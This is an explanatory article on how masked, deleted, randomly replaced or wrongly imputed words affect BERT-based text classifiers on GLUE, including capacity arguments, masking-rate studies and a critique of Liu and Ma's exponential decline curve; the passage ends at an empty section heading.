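# How missing and corrupted words affect pretrained language models, and what artificial imputation noise tests show

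## Missing, wrong and guessed words in the input of a text classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Since about 2018, developers have usually started from a pretrained language model, a neural network that has already learned a good deal about a language from a large body of text and needs only a little further training for the task. The text that reaches a classifier is often damaged. Scanners fail on smudged words, speech recognisers get words wrong, typists make mistakes, and a program that tries to repair the damage may guess wrong. Such damage to the words of an input is called corruption, and it leaves the text's label unchanged.

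### From a sentence to a label

The sentence "It proves quite compelling as an intense, brooding character study" comes from a collection of film reviews and is labelled "positive". *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022) uses it as an example, and this section does too.

A neural network works on numbers, so a tokenizer first splits the sentence into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, in which every token has an identifying number. In the course page *Large Language Models*, "ghost" becomes 5745. BERT, which Google researchers described in 2018 and many corruption studies build on, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens. A common word is one token, while a rarer word is split into several, such as "flight" and "less" for "flightless" in an example from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). The tokenizer also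 puts a special classification token before the sentence and a separator after it.

The model then looks up a vector, which is a list of numbers, for each token. In the smaller of the two original BERT models, this vector has 768 entries and is the sum of three vectors: one for the token, one for its position in the sequence, and one that marks whether it belongs to the first or the second sentence, since some tasks supply a pair. The vectors then pass through twelve layers. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention mixes a weighted share of the vectors of all the other tokens, to the left and to the right, into each token's vector. By the last layer, the vector at "compelling" depends on "quite" before it and "character study" after it. A network that turns a text into such context-dependent vectors is called an encoder.

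The final vector of the classification token, C, stands for the whole input. On top of it sits the classification head, a small grid of weights W with one row per label. Multiplying C by each row gives one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

P(positive) = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

where s₁ is the score for "positive" and s₂ the score for "negative". Scores of 3 and −1 would give "positive" a probability of about 0.98. With two labels the head has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights, against 110 million in the encoder underneath. FAU's *Sentiment Analysis with Transformers*, a university web demonstration, applies the head of a smaller BERT to every token and plots the two scores as a point, so that a visitor can watch the words of a sentence drift towards one label or the other from layer to layer.

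The weights come from two rounds of training. In the first, pretraining, BERT was trained on about 3.3 billion words of unlabelled text from books and English Wikipedia. The procedure picked words at random, replaced most of them with a placeholder and a few with random words, and adjusted the weights so that the network could predict the originals from their surroundings. BERT was also trained to tell whether one passage actually followed another. In the second round, fine-tuning, developers add the head and continue training on labelled examples of one task. Devlin and colleagues updated all the weights at this stage. Other researchers freeze the encoder and train only the parts added on top of it, as Liu and Ma (2025) did for their experiments on damaged text in *Navigating Data Corruption in Machine Learning*.

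Devlin and colleagues point out that the [MASK] placeholder never occurs in ordinary fine-tuning. A sentence with a hidden word is therefore unlike the clean reviews used to train the classification head, though it resembles the encoder's pretraining data.

### One sentence, damaged five ways

Suppose that something happens to the word "compelling". The classifier might then receive any of these:

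| Damage | Text that reaches the classifier | What is left of the word |
|---|---|---|
| None | It proves quite compelling as an intense, brooding character study. | Everything |
| Masking | It proves quite MASK as an intense, brooding character study. | Its place |
| Deletion | It proves quite as an intense, brooding character study. | Nothing |
| Random replacement | It proves quite gallon as an intense, brooding character study. | A false word in its place |
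| Good imputation | It proves quite gripping as an intense, brooding character study. | Roughly its meaning |
| Bad imputation | It proves quite tedious as an intense, brooding character study. | A false but fluent word in its place |

Masking replaces a word with a placeholder, which removes the word's meaning but keeps its position and the positions of all the other words. Two placeholders are in use, and BERT treats them slightly differently. The mask token is the placeholder used in BERT's pretraining. The unknown-word token stands for input that the vocabulary cannot represent, which is rare because the tokenizer can usually break a strange word into pieces. Liu and Ma mention both tokens when they describe their masking.

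Deletion removes the word and moves every later word up one position, with no token to mark the loss. The only trace here is the awkward join "quite as", and in many sentences there would be no trace. Deleting "brooding" instead, for example, would leave good English.

Random replacement swaps the original word for one drawn from the vocabulary. If the draw produces "gallon", self-attention processes it like any genuine word and mixes its vector into the others. Only its oddness in context marks it as wrong. "Gallon" is neutral about films, but the draw could just as well have produced a negative word such as "awful".

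Imputation means filling in a missing word with a guess before the text reaches the model. The guess may restore the original word or supply one that is close enough for the purpose, like "gripping". A wrong guess is in one respect worse for the classifier than a mask, because it hides the fact that a word was missing. In experiments with an artificial gap-filler, the wrong guess is a random word, such as "gallon". A real language model's wrong guess is more likely to be a word like "tedious", which fits the grammar and points to the opposite label.

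All these versions keep "intense" and "brooding", and a reader forced to guess would probably still say the review is favourable. Some experiments remove more. Talman and colleagues use word-class removal, which deletes every word of one part of speech. When they removed the adjectives, this sentence became "it proves quite as an, brooding character study". Such studies remove the words that an automatic tagger labels as adjectives, and the tagger presumably missed "brooding".

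### The GLUE tasks and their chance levels

Most of the experiments use GLUE, a set of nine English tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled from existing datasets. The film-review sentence belongs to one of them, SST-2. These are the eight that matter for corruption studies:

| Task | Question | Training examples | Metric | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Is this sentence grammatical? | 8,500 | Matthews correlation | 0 |
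| SST-2 | Is this film-review sentence positive or negative? | 67,000 | Accuracy | 50% |
| MRPC | Do these two news sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | Accuracy, F1 | 50% |
| QQP | Do these two Quora questions mean the same? | 364,000 | Accuracy, F1 | 50% |
| STS-B | How similar are these two sentences, from 1 to 5? | 7,000 | Pearson and Spearman correlation | 0 |
| MNLI | Does the first sentence entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | 393,000 | Accuracy | 33% |
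| QNLI | Does this Wikipedia sentence answer the question? | 105,000 | Accuracy | 50% |
| RTE | Does the first text entail the second? | 2,500 | Accuracy | 50% |

The ninth task, WNLI, tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to. Some sentences from its training set reappear in the development set with the opposite label, so a model that memorises the training examples gets them wrong. Talman and colleagues leave WNLI out for this reason, and Liu and Ma's eight tasks don't include it either.

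Accuracy is the share of correct answers. F1 combines two rates for one chosen label: how many of the model's "yes" answers are right, and how many of the true "yes" cases it finds. Corruption studies mostly report plain accuracy. For STS-B, Pearson correlation measures how closely the predicted similarities follow the human ones along a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their order. The Matthews correlation used for CoLA suits tasks in which one label is much more common than the other. From the counts of true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN) it is

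MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for uninformed guessing. A model that always answers "grammatical" makes its formula 0/0, which by convention counts as 0, whatever the model's accuracy.

Chance levels matter a great deal when the text is damaged. An accuracy of 60% is 10 points better than guessing on RTE but 27 points better on MNLI. Liu and Ma therefore subtract one half from scores on tasks with two labels and one third from scores on MNLI before they average. This helps, but it doesn't account for unbalanced labels. Wang and colleagues report that 68% of the pairs in MRPC are paraphrases and 63% of those in QQP are not. A model that has learned only which label is more common from its damaged input can score about 68% on MRPC, which would wrongly appear to be 18 points better than guessing.

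The best of the first baselines on the GLUE benchmark averaged 70.0, BERT reached 80.5 within the year, and by 2022 Talman and colleagues treated "super-human performance" on such tests as well known. A high GLUE score is now weak evidence of a model's quality. Researchers studying corrupted text often use GLUE because scores on the clean text are high and well known, which makes a drop easy to measure.

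Keeping the original labels after words are removed or changed can make some labels wrong, and the problem varies by task. A favourable review that has lost a few words is still favourable. In CoLA, however, the label records whether the sentence is grammatical, and a grammatical sentence that loses its verb usually becomes ungrammatical. A model that then answers "ungrammatical" is right about the text it received but is marked wrong. Entailment labels can also become wrong when the lost word is "not". Part of any fall in the score, above all on CoLA, therefore comes from these incorrect labels rather than from a weakness of the model.

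### Damage in training and damage in testing

Researchers can corrupt the examples a model learns from or the inputs on which they later test it. Talman and colleagues run every experiment in three forms: damaged training data with clean test data, clean training data with damaged test data, and damage in both. (Their "test" data are GLUE's development sets, because the labels of the real test sets are not public.)

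Corrupting the training data tests whether a model can still learn the task from bad examples. If "compelling" is missing from one review, it may well be intact in another, so across 67,000 examples a model can still learn to link the word with the positive label despite a lot of random loss. Liu and Ma's practical example is digitising old texts, where some words are illegible but the labels are correct.

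Corruption at test time doesn't average out in this way, because the model has to label each sentence from what is left of it. The damaged sentence may also be unlike anything in the training data, which can hurt accuracy even if enough information remains to find the right label. The third condition helps separate these two effects. If a model trained on damaged text does better on damaged tests than a model trained on clean text, some of the clean-trained model's losses came from unfamiliarity rather than from the missing words.

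So a finding from one setting does not carry over to the other. A hospital has the first problem if it trains a classifier on badly scanned notes and applies it to typed ones, and the second if it trains the classifier on typed notes and applies it to badly scanned ones.

### Known gaps and unknown gaps

Missing or wrong words are much easier to repair when a program knows where they are. Liu and Ma call the task exact imputation when the positions of the missing items are known, as they are in masked text, and general imputation when they are not. Their example of general imputation is a traffic detector that reports an empty stretch of road, where the program cannot tell whether the road is empty or the detector missed a car. Deletion and random replacement create the same difficulty in text, because any word might be wrong and, after a deletion, a word might be missing between any two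 others.

General imputation can spoil words that were already correct. If a text of 1,000 words has 10 wrong ones, a corrector that checks every word and spoils just 2% of the correct ones will introduce about 20 new errors. Even if it fixes all 10 original errors, the text ends up with about twice as many as it started with. An exact imputer fills only the 10 gaps it is given, so it cannot change the other 990 words.

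### Why words go missing

It also matters which words are lost. Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of loss depends on, a scheme that goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976). Rubin studied when an analyst may ignore the process that made the gaps. The terms have shifted somewhat since then, and Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) note in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* that the 1976 paper does not contain the phrase "missing completely at random". Their stricter definitions of the three types are as follows, where Y is the complete text and M is the pattern of gaps:

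- **Missing completely at random.** The probability of any pattern M is the same whatever the text Y. A faulty connection drops one word in twenty, and it makes no difference which word it is.
- **Missing at random.** The probability of a pattern may depend on what is still visible, but not on the missing words themselves. A library scans reviews from the 1920s and the 1990s, and the old newsprint loses more words. If the date is on record, and within each decade every word runs the same risk, the loss is of this type.
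- **Missing not at random.** The probability depends on the missing words even after one takes account of everything visible. A scanner that loses rare names more often than common words is a case of this, and so is a website filter that blanks out the swear words in angry reviews.

*MechDetect* (2025) extends the same three types from missing values to errors in general, so they also cover wrong words. For example, a typist who misspells unfamiliar names produces errors not at random.

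When each word is masked with the same fixed probability, the words are missing completely at random. This is convenient for experiments, but real data are rarely missing this way, according to *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (2025). Word-class removal is the opposite extreme, because whether a word disappears depends entirely on its class. Rubin's conditions concern statistical estimates and don't guarantee anything about a classifier's accuracy, but the way words go missing affects how far one can trust a test of imputation. For example, a gap-filler might correctly restore 80% of common words and 10% of rare names. If names make up 5% of a text and the gaps fall at random, it fills about 77% of the gaps correctly. If the text comes from a scanner that often misreads names, so that half the gaps are names, it fills only 45% correctly.

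## What theory predicts about lost words and wrong words

If every word of a text is equally likely to be damaged, we can use information theory to calculate exactly how much it helps to know which words are wrong. The theory treats damage as a channel that words pass through, with some coming out damaged. A channel's capacity is the most information per word that it can carry reliably, measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

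### Erased words and swapped words

Take a vocabulary of V words. An erasure channel turns each word into a blank with probability p and delivers the others intact, as masking does. A symmetric channel swaps each word, again with probability p, for one of the other V − 1 words picked at random, which is random replacement. With logarithms to base 2, the capacities are

erasure: (1 − p) log V

replacement: log V − h(p) − p log(V − 1)

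where h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). This h(p) is the number of bits per word that it takes to write down which words are damaged. It is 0 if none or all of them are, and it peaks at 1 when p is one half. In a large vocabulary log(V − 1) is practically the same as log V, so the two capacities differ by almost exactly h(p).

BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens makes log V about 14.9 bits. At p = 0.3, the capacity is 10.4 bits per word with masking and 9.5 with random replacement. The 0.88-bit difference is the value of knowing which words are damaged. Replacing 30% of the words reduces the capacity as much as masking 36% of them.

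That penalty is small because the vocabulary is large. In an alphabet of two symbols, erasing 30% leaves 0.7 bits per symbol, while swapping 30% leaves only 0.12. Weidmann and Lechner (2009), in *A Fresh Look at Coding for q-ary Symmetric Channels*, point out that for very large alphabets the share of capacity that survives swapping approaches the share that survives erasure. Their decoding scheme, which helps explain why, splits each symbol into bits and decodes all the first bits, then all the second bits, and so on. Once the decoder finds a wrong bit in a symbol, it treats the later bits of that symbol as erased. This loses nothing, because the rest of a wrong symbol is random. Most of a wrong symbol therefore does no more harm than a gap, and the extra loss comes from having to detect that the symbol is wrong. A classifier would do something similar if it ignored "gallon" in a film review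 because the word doesn't fit.

The figure of 0.88 bits cannot be converted into points of accuracy. It assumes an ideal decoder and a sender who has added redundancy to suit the channel. It also assumes that all words are equally likely, since a sender reaches the capacity of the erasure channel by using all the symbols equally often (*Fountain Codes under Maximum Likelihood Decoding*, 2017). In English, "the" is far more common than "brooding", and words help to predict their neighbours. A classifier also doesn't try to recover the text. It needs at most one bit to choose between "positive" and "negative", and that bit may depend on a single word.

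The ranking of masking and random replacement is more certain than the size of the difference between them. Filling each gap in a masked text with a random word from the vocabulary produces a randomly replaced text, but nothing can reliably reverse the change. An ideal reader can therefore never do better on the replaced text than on the masked one, whatever the language or task. Nor can it do better on a text with deletions, since removing the masks and closing the gaps produces one. This argument does not rank deletion against random replacement, and deletion has no comparably simple capacity formula.

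An ideal reader of English should gain less than h(p) from knowing the positions of the wrong words, because the context already reveals many of them. A real classifier may lose more than an ideal reader would, since it may treat "gallon" as a genuine part of the review.

Diffusion language models provide a test of this. Developers train them to repair damaged text, and they generate text by starting from pure noise and removing it in steps. In *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025) trained these models on masks, random words and mixtures of both. They describe random words as a "strictly more difficult version" of the masking problem, because the model has to find the wrong tokens before it can correct them. The models trained on random words were 3.2% worse at predicting text than those trained on masks when both used little compute,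 and 1.7% worse when both used a thousand times more. This fits the idea that not knowing where the wrong words are is a modest handicap, at least for a model that has had a lot of practice with wrong words, far more than a classifier fine-tuned on clean reviews.

### How pretraining prepares a model for gaps

How BERT handles a damaged sentence depends partly on the kinds of damage used in its pretraining. Devlin and colleagues chose 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict. They replaced 80% of these with the mask token and 10% with a random word, and left the other 10% unchanged. A passage of 1,000 tokens thus contained about 120 masks and 15 random words.

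The mixture is meant to reduce the mismatch with fine-tuning, which has no masks. If the network had to predict only masked positions, it could neglect all the visible words. With the mixture, any visible word might be wrong or one that the network has to predict, so it has to check every word against its context. In Devlin and colleagues' example, "my dog is hairy" sometimes becomes "my dog is apple".

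In their own tests, the mixture made little difference when they fine-tuned the whole network. Accuracy on MNLI was 84.2% with the mixture, 84.3% with masks alone and 83.6% with random words alone. The mixture mattered more when they froze the encoder and used its vectors to find names in text, where the score was 94.9 with the mixture and 94.0 with masks alone. A frozen encoder can't adapt to text without masks. This is relevant to Liu and Ma, who also froze their encoder.

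**How much masking a model can learn from.** The 15% rate was a guess at a balance between masking too little, which slows learning, and masking too much, which leaves no context to predict from. *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (Wettig, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested other rates by pretraining large encoders and fine-tuning them on intact sentences. MNLI accuracy was 84.2% after masking at 15%, 84.5% at 40% and 80.8% at 80%, a rate that left only "we", "high" and "models" in one of the paper's example sentences. Without pretraining, accuracy was 61.5%. The best rate rose with model size, from 15% for the smallest model to 20% for a medium-sized one and about 40% for the large one.

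A higher masking rate corrupts more of the context and gives the model more words to predict. Wettig and colleagues separated these two effects by masking different words in several copies of the same text. When the model predicted 40% of the tokens, cutting corruption from 40% to 5% raised MNLI accuracy from 84.5% to 86.9%. When corruption stayed at 40%, halving the number of predictions lowered accuracy from 84.5% to 83.7%. So corruption lowered accuracy, and heavy masking helped only because it gave the model more predictions to learn from in each sentence.

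If that is right, heavy masking should lose its advantage once more training no longer helps the model. *UltraBERT* (Park, Lee and Kang, 2026) tested this by training encoders on one to five trillion tokens, until their scores stopped improving. The smallest model's average GLUE score was 89.5 at a masking rate of 6%, 88.9 at 15%, 88.3 at 30% and 87.5 at 50%. Two larger models showed the same decline, which contradicts the earlier advice to mask more in larger models. Only document search did best at 50%. Most developers train for less time and choose rates in between. *NeoBERT* (2025) replaced BERT's recipe with a 20% rate and used only mask tokens, and *Avey-B* (2026) also chose 20% after finding 20–30% close to the best.

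These studies suggest that an encoder can learn a great deal from badly damaged text if there is enough of it. However, all the scores come from intact test sentences, so they provide little evidence about how well a trained classifier works when words are missing.

**Masks, random words or similar words.** Cui, Che and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Pre-trained Models for Chinese Natural Language Processing*, compared what to put in place of the chosen words. They kept the rate at 15%, left a tenth of the chosen words unchanged and varied the rest:

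- masks only;
- BERT's mixture of masks and a few random words;
- random words only;
- mostly similar words, with a few random ones.

A program chose the similar words by comparing word vectors, so it might replace "predict" with "calculate". On two Chinese reading-comprehension datasets, similar words gave the best results, and random words alone beat both methods that relied on masks. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the mask token, which never appears in fine-tuning. Similar words also keep the sentence fluent, so the task becomes correcting a text. The gain was modest, as removing similar words from their full model, MacBERT, lowered its average over eight tasks from 87.18 to 86.88.

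The advantage of random words over masks does not appear in the English results. Devlin and colleagues found that random words alone did slightly worse than masks on MNLI, and Wettig and colleagues found that mixing in random words did not help on most tasks. The studies differ in language, tasks and training schedule, so the disagreement has no obvious single cause.

There is better evidence that plausible wrong words make good training material, because a model has to read the context closely to catch them. Park and colleagues compared ordinary masking with a method in which a small model fills the gaps and the main model learns to spot the filled-in words. When both methods damaged the same share of words, the second gave better classification, with the largest gain at about 15%. At 50%, the small model had too little context to offer plausible words, and the gain shrank. These results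 don't show that plausible wrong words are harmless in a classifier's input.

Mask tokens can still be unfamiliar input for BERT's classification head, because pretraining includes billions of them but fine-tuning includes none. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, looked for effects of this mismatch in RoBERTa, a successor of BERT. They ran about five million tokens of text through the model twice, once with 15% of the tokens masked and once intact, and counted how many dimensions were needed to capture 90% of the variation in each layer's vectors. The masked text needed more dimensions in almost every layer, and the difference was larger in the deeper layers.

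Meng and colleagues argue that a mask enters the network with no content except its position, so its representation must take in enough information from the other words for the network to predict any word in the vocabulary. They say this information is held in directions that real words don't use. They also prove that some separation of this kind between masks and real words must arise, though the proof covers only self-attention and not the other parts of each layer. When they kept masks out of the encoder during pretraining, GLUE scores improved.

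A head fine-tuned on clean text therefore has little chance to learn what activity in those directions means. A mask in a test sentence removes a word, and it may also push the classification vector in directions for which the head has no useful weights. Fine-tuning on masked text should reduce this problem. The network probably handles the unknown-word token less well than the mask token, because pretraining never used it to mark a word to predict.

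### Training noise as smoothing

There is also reason to expect that a little damage to the training data is harmless or even helpful. In *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied networks that predict the next word from the words before it. During training, they replaced each earlier word, with probability γ, with either a blank or a random word drawn according to how common it is.

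Suppose that the model looks only one word back, and consider all the places where "brooding" appears in the noisy text. In a share 1 − γ of them the word is genuine, and what follows is whatever normally follows "brooding". In the remaining share γ the noise put "brooding" there by chance, so what follows is just a typical English word. The chance that word b follows word a in the noisy text is therefore

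(1 − γ) × P(b after a) + γ × P(b)

Builders of older, count-based language models used this formula on purpose and called it interpolation. A count-based model gives zero probability to any pair of words it has never seen. Mixing in each word's overall frequency fixes this and stops the model from relying too much on a few rare examples.

Blanks have a similar effect, making the network's predictions a weighted average over full and partial contexts. If each word in a two-word context is blanked independently with probability γ = 0.2, both words remain 64% of the time, one remains 32% of the time and neither remains 4% of the time.

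Xie and colleagues measured the benefit as a drop in perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing among. On a text collection of about 15 million training words, perplexity on clean test text fell from 123.6 without noise to 110.7 with blanks and 111.3 with random words. On a smaller collection, where the networks already had another protection against memorising, the gains were about two points or less.

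By analogy, a classifier trained on reviews with some missing words should learn to use several cues instead of one, and blanks and random words should have nearly the same effect. The analogy is loose, because Xie and colleagues tuned γ for the best results, while nobody tunes the error rate of a faulty scanner. Smoothing also helps most when data are scarce. In addition, Xie and colleagues drew their random words by frequency, so most were common words such as "the". Liu and Ma describe choosing words at random from the vocabulary, which would insert many more rare words if every entry is equally likely.

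### From rare patterns to a curve

Liu and Ma go further and propose a formula for the whole course of the decline, from intact training data to a complete loss of words:

S = a(1 − e^(−λ(1−p)))

Here S is the model's score above chance, p is the missing ratio, and a and λ are constants they fit to the results. They derive the formula from the idea that a model's score comes from finding patterns in the training data, each of which is unlikely to appear in any given example.

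1. A pattern turns up in any one training example with a small probability r. In n examples it turns up λ = n × r times on average.
2. When n is large and r is small, the number of appearances follows the Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly j appearances is λ^j e^(−λ) / j!.
3. Damage destroys each appearance with probability p. The appearances that survive also follow a Poisson distribution, with the lower average λ(1 − p).
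4. Setting j = 0 gives the probability that none survives, e^(−λ(1−p)). The model finds the pattern if at least one survives, which has probability 1 − e^(−λ(1−p)).
5. If the score is proportional to the share of patterns found, multiplying by a constant a gives the formula.

With no damage, the score is S₀ = a(1 − e^(−λ)), so a = S₀ / (1 − e^(−λ)). The constant a is the score the model would approach if every pattern appeared many times. When all the words are missing, S is zero.

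The score falls slowly at first and then steeply, because the first words lost mostly carry information that the remaining words repeat. At λ = 3.5, close to the value that Liu and Ma fit to their GLUE results, losing half the words should leave 85% of the clean score, and losing 80% should leave about half. They call this diminishing return a universal rule of machine learning, but a good fit doesn't establish that, because many other mechanisms produce a curve that levels off. Several steps of their argument are also doubtful.

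**Patterns of several words.** Step 3 uses p, the chance of losing a word, as the chance of losing a pattern. That is correct only for patterns of one word, such as "compelling". "Not bad" needs both of its words. If words disappear independently, a pattern of k words survives with probability (1 − p)^k, and the formula becomes

S = a(1 − e^(−λ(1−p)^k))

The difference is large. With λ kept at 3.5, the share of the clean score that should remain is:

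| Words in the pattern | 30% of words missing | 50% missing | 80% missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 85% | 52% |
| 2 | 85% | 60% | 13% |
| 4 | 59% | 20% | under 1% |

The original formula may still fit well if most of the score on a benchmark comes from single informative words. The fit would then reflect a property of the benchmark, and scores should fall much sooner on a task that depends on longer phrases.

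Since λ is n × r, it should grow with the size of the dataset and so differ between tasks. MNLI has more than 150 times as many training examples as RTE, the other entailment task. If a typical pattern appeared 3.5 times in RTE and were equally common in MNLI, it would appear about 550 times there. Masking 99% of the words would still leave five or six copies, so the MNLI score should barely change. Liu and Ma fit a single λ to the average of eight tasks, and such an average can follow the formula closely even if no single task does. The argument also assumes that every pattern is equally frequent and that a model can learn a pattern from one intact copy, neither of which is likely for real words and networks.

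The formula depends on n and p only through n × r × (1 − p), so doubling the dataset should exactly cancel the loss of half the words, and ten times the data should cancel a loss of 90%. Patterns of k words require 1/(1 − p)^k times the data, or 16 times for four-word patterns at p = 0.5, but the recovery should again be complete. In Liu and Ma's experiments with datasets of different sizes, however, extra data made up only part of the loss. One possible reason is that more examples don't reduce the mismatch between masked training sentences and intact test sentences. Whatever the cause, the Poisson argument leaves out something that matters, even though its curve has the right shape.

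The argument does not cover test sentences, which have no spare copies to make up for a lost word, only their other cues. If a review has m one-word cues, each enough to give the right label, and each is masked independently with probability p, at least one survives with probability 1 − p^m. With three cues, such as "compelling", "intense" and "brooding", and p = 0.5, that probability is 88%. If the label depends on a single "not", it is 50%. Test-time masking should therefore do less harm to sentiment classification, where sentences tend to contain several cues, than to entailment.

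Random replacement also adds false cues, which the formula does not account for. In training, these mostly cancel out because a stray "awful" lands in favourable reviews about as often as in unfavourable ones. A single test sentence offers no such averaging, so one stray "awful" may be enough to change the predicted label.

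## Experiments that mask random words in the training data

Liu and Ma fitted their exponential curve to the results of an experiment in which they masked random words in the GLUE training data. They posted a first preprint in 2024 and published the final version in the journal *Future Internet* in May 2025. Half of the work concerns GLUE, and the other half a program that learns to control traffic lights when it cannot detect all the cars.

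### Scores from intact to fully masked text

They trained BERT-base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, on CoLA, SST-2, MRPC, STS-B, QQP, MNLI, QNLI and RTE. Each word in the training sentences had a probability p of being replaced by a placeholder, and the labels stayed the same. They chose the training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of epochs (passes through the training data), on intact text and kept them fixed at every masking level. This makes the levels easy to compare, but it may understate what a model can learn from heavily masked text, which might need other settings.

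The score is an average over the eight tasks, using the Matthews correlation for CoLA, the mean of the two correlations for STS-B, and accuracy minus the chance level for the other six. The table shows about half of the twenty missing ratios tested. Retention R is the share of the above-chance score that remains after masking, and the last column gives the fitted curve's value.

| Missing ratio p | Score | Retention R | Fitted curve |
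|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4669 | 100% | 0.461 |
| 0.05 | 0.4663 | 99.9% | 0.458 |
| 0.1 | 0.4588 | 98% | 0.455 |
| 0.2 | 0.4455 | 95% | 0.447 |
| 0.3 | 0.4283 | 92% | 0.435 |
| 0.5 | 0.3906 | 84% | 0.393 |
| 0.7 | 0.3186 | 68% | 0.310 |
| 0.8 | 0.2375 | 51% | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.1654 | 35% | 0.141 |
| 0.95 | 0.0897 | 19% | 0.077 |
| 1.0 | 0.0081 | 2% | 0 |

The score barely changed when one training word in twenty was missing, and it fell by about a sixth when half were missing. If a model got 90% right on a two-label task with no words missing, and its score fell at the average rate, its accuracy would be 88% with a fifth of the training words missing, 83% with half missing and 64% with nine tenths missing.

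The last of these figures is surprisingly high. At p = 0.9, a ten-word sentence keeps one word on average, and about a third of such sentences keep none. A single training sentence masked this heavily carries almost no information, but across thousands of sentences the surviving words still provide some evidence about which words go with which label.

### How much the good fit shows

The fitted constants are a = 0.475 and λ = 3.517. At p = 0.5, the exponent λ(1 − p) is 1.76, and e^−1.76 is 0.172. The curve gives 0.475 × 0.828 = 0.393, compared with a measured score of 0.391. At p = 0.9, the exponent is 0.352, and the curve gives 0.475 × 0.297 = 0.141, well below the measured 0.165.

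Liu and Ma report an R² of 0.995, meaning the curve accounts for 99.5% of the variation in the scores. Recomputing R² from the twenty published scores gives the same value. But the errors follow a pattern. The measured scores lie above the curve when very few words are missing, mostly below it in the middle, and above it again from p = 0.85 onwards. An average of several curves with different values of λ would show the same deviations from a single curve, as one would expect if the tasks differ in how often their useful patterns appear.

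A high R² also does little to support the Poisson argument in particular, because other formulas fit almost as well. Writing x for 1 − p, take the hyperbola

S = 0.58x / (x + 0.243)

whose two constants simply make it pass through the measured scores at p = 0 and p = 0.5. It has an R² of about 0.99 over all twenty points, and at p = 0.9 it gives 0.169, closer to the measured score than the exponential. Nobody has proposed a mechanism for this hyperbola.

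There is also a problem with how Liu and Ma interpret λ. Their traffic experiment gave a λ of about 7.5, and they conclude that traffic control is more sensitive to corruption than the language tasks. For missing data, their own formula implies the opposite over most of the range. A larger λ means that each pattern appears more often, so more copies can disappear before the score suffers. Their measurements agree with the formula here. With half of the vehicles undetected, the traffic program kept 92% of its reward, while the GLUE models kept 84% of their score with half of the words masked. (The comparison is rough, since a traffic program that sees no cars at all would still earn some reward.)

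### What the average score hides

Subtracting chance levels lowers the maximum average score from 1 to 0.646. A perfect model would get 1 on CoLA, 1 on STS-B, one half on each of the five two-label tasks and two thirds on MNLI. The clean score of 0.4669 is therefore 72% of the maximum.

The subtraction also gives the tasks unequal weights. Going from perfect performance to guessing lowers the average twice as much on CoLA or STS-B as on SST-2. Applying the same formula to the results that Devlin and colleagues published for a fully fine-tuned BERT-base gives an average of about 0.46, assuming accuracies of 85% on MRPC and 90% on QQP, for which they reported F1 instead. STS-B contributes nearly a quarter of that average, CoLA about a seventh and RTE less than a twentieth. Losing all ability on RTE would lower the average by only 0.02, about as much as the measured drop between p = 0 and p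 = 0.2.

The extra weight on CoLA is unfortunate because masking words is more likely to make the labels wrong there than in the other tasks, and those wrong labels cause some of the decline in the average.

In their first preprint, Liu and Ma also plotted each task separately, and MRPC and RTE depart from the common curve. These two tasks have the smallest training sets in the group and the least precise results. RTE's development set has 277 examples, so accuracy on it has a standard error of about three percentage points. MRPC's labels are also unbalanced, so a model that always predicts the more common label still scores 0.18 at p = 1.0, where the common curve is zero. The average curve is smoother than the curves for individual tasks, and results on another small dataset may not follow it closely.

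### Details that the description leaves open

Several facts about the experiment are uncertain, and some of them affect what the scores mean.

Liu and Ma write that they froze the encoder and trained only the layers on top of it on damaged text, but their learning rates and clean score suggest that the whole network was learning. The learning rates lie between 0.00001 and 0.00005, the usual range for fine-tuning all of BERT, while developers who train only a new head normally use much larger rates. The clean score of 0.467 is slightly higher than the roughly 0.46 that a fully fine-tuned BERT-base would get by their formula. A small head on a frozen BERT usually does far worse, particularly on CoLA and MNLI.

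The results show what a classification head can learn from fixed vectors of sentences with masked words if the encoder was frozen, or how ordinary fine-tuning handles those sentences if it was not. Results for fine-tuning are more useful because most developers fine-tune the encoder.

The paper describes the placeholder for masked words as the unknown-word token in one passage and the mask token in another, and the journal version still contains both descriptions. BERT probably handles the mask token better, so the choice could change the results, especially if the encoder is frozen.

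The test sentences seem to have been left intact, since the paper describes masking "training samples" and never mentions damage to the test sentences. The result at p = 1.0, where every word in the training data is masked, also points this way. If the test sentences had also consisted entirely of placeholders, the models would have had no words to use and should have predicted the most common label every time. On MRPC and QQP alone, this would have produced an average of about 0.04, with little variation between runs. The actual score was 0.008, with a standard error of 0.023. Such erratic results are more likely if models trained only on placeholders were then tested on real sentences. This evidence is weak, because 0.04 is less than two standard errors from the actual score.

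The journal version gives standard errors for the average score, which rise from 0.0015 at p = 0.1 to 0.0227 at p = 1.0, but not the number of training runs behind them. The small irregularities in the scores are about what one would expect from these errors. For example, the score is higher at p = 0.35 (0.4312) than at p = 0.3 (0.4283), but the difference is too small to interpret.

The appendix lists eight tasks but nine sets of training settings. The list of tasks includes WNLI and omits STS-B. STS-B was most likely left out by mistake, because a clean average of 0.467 would be very hard to reach without its large contribution.

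### Whether more data makes up for the missing words

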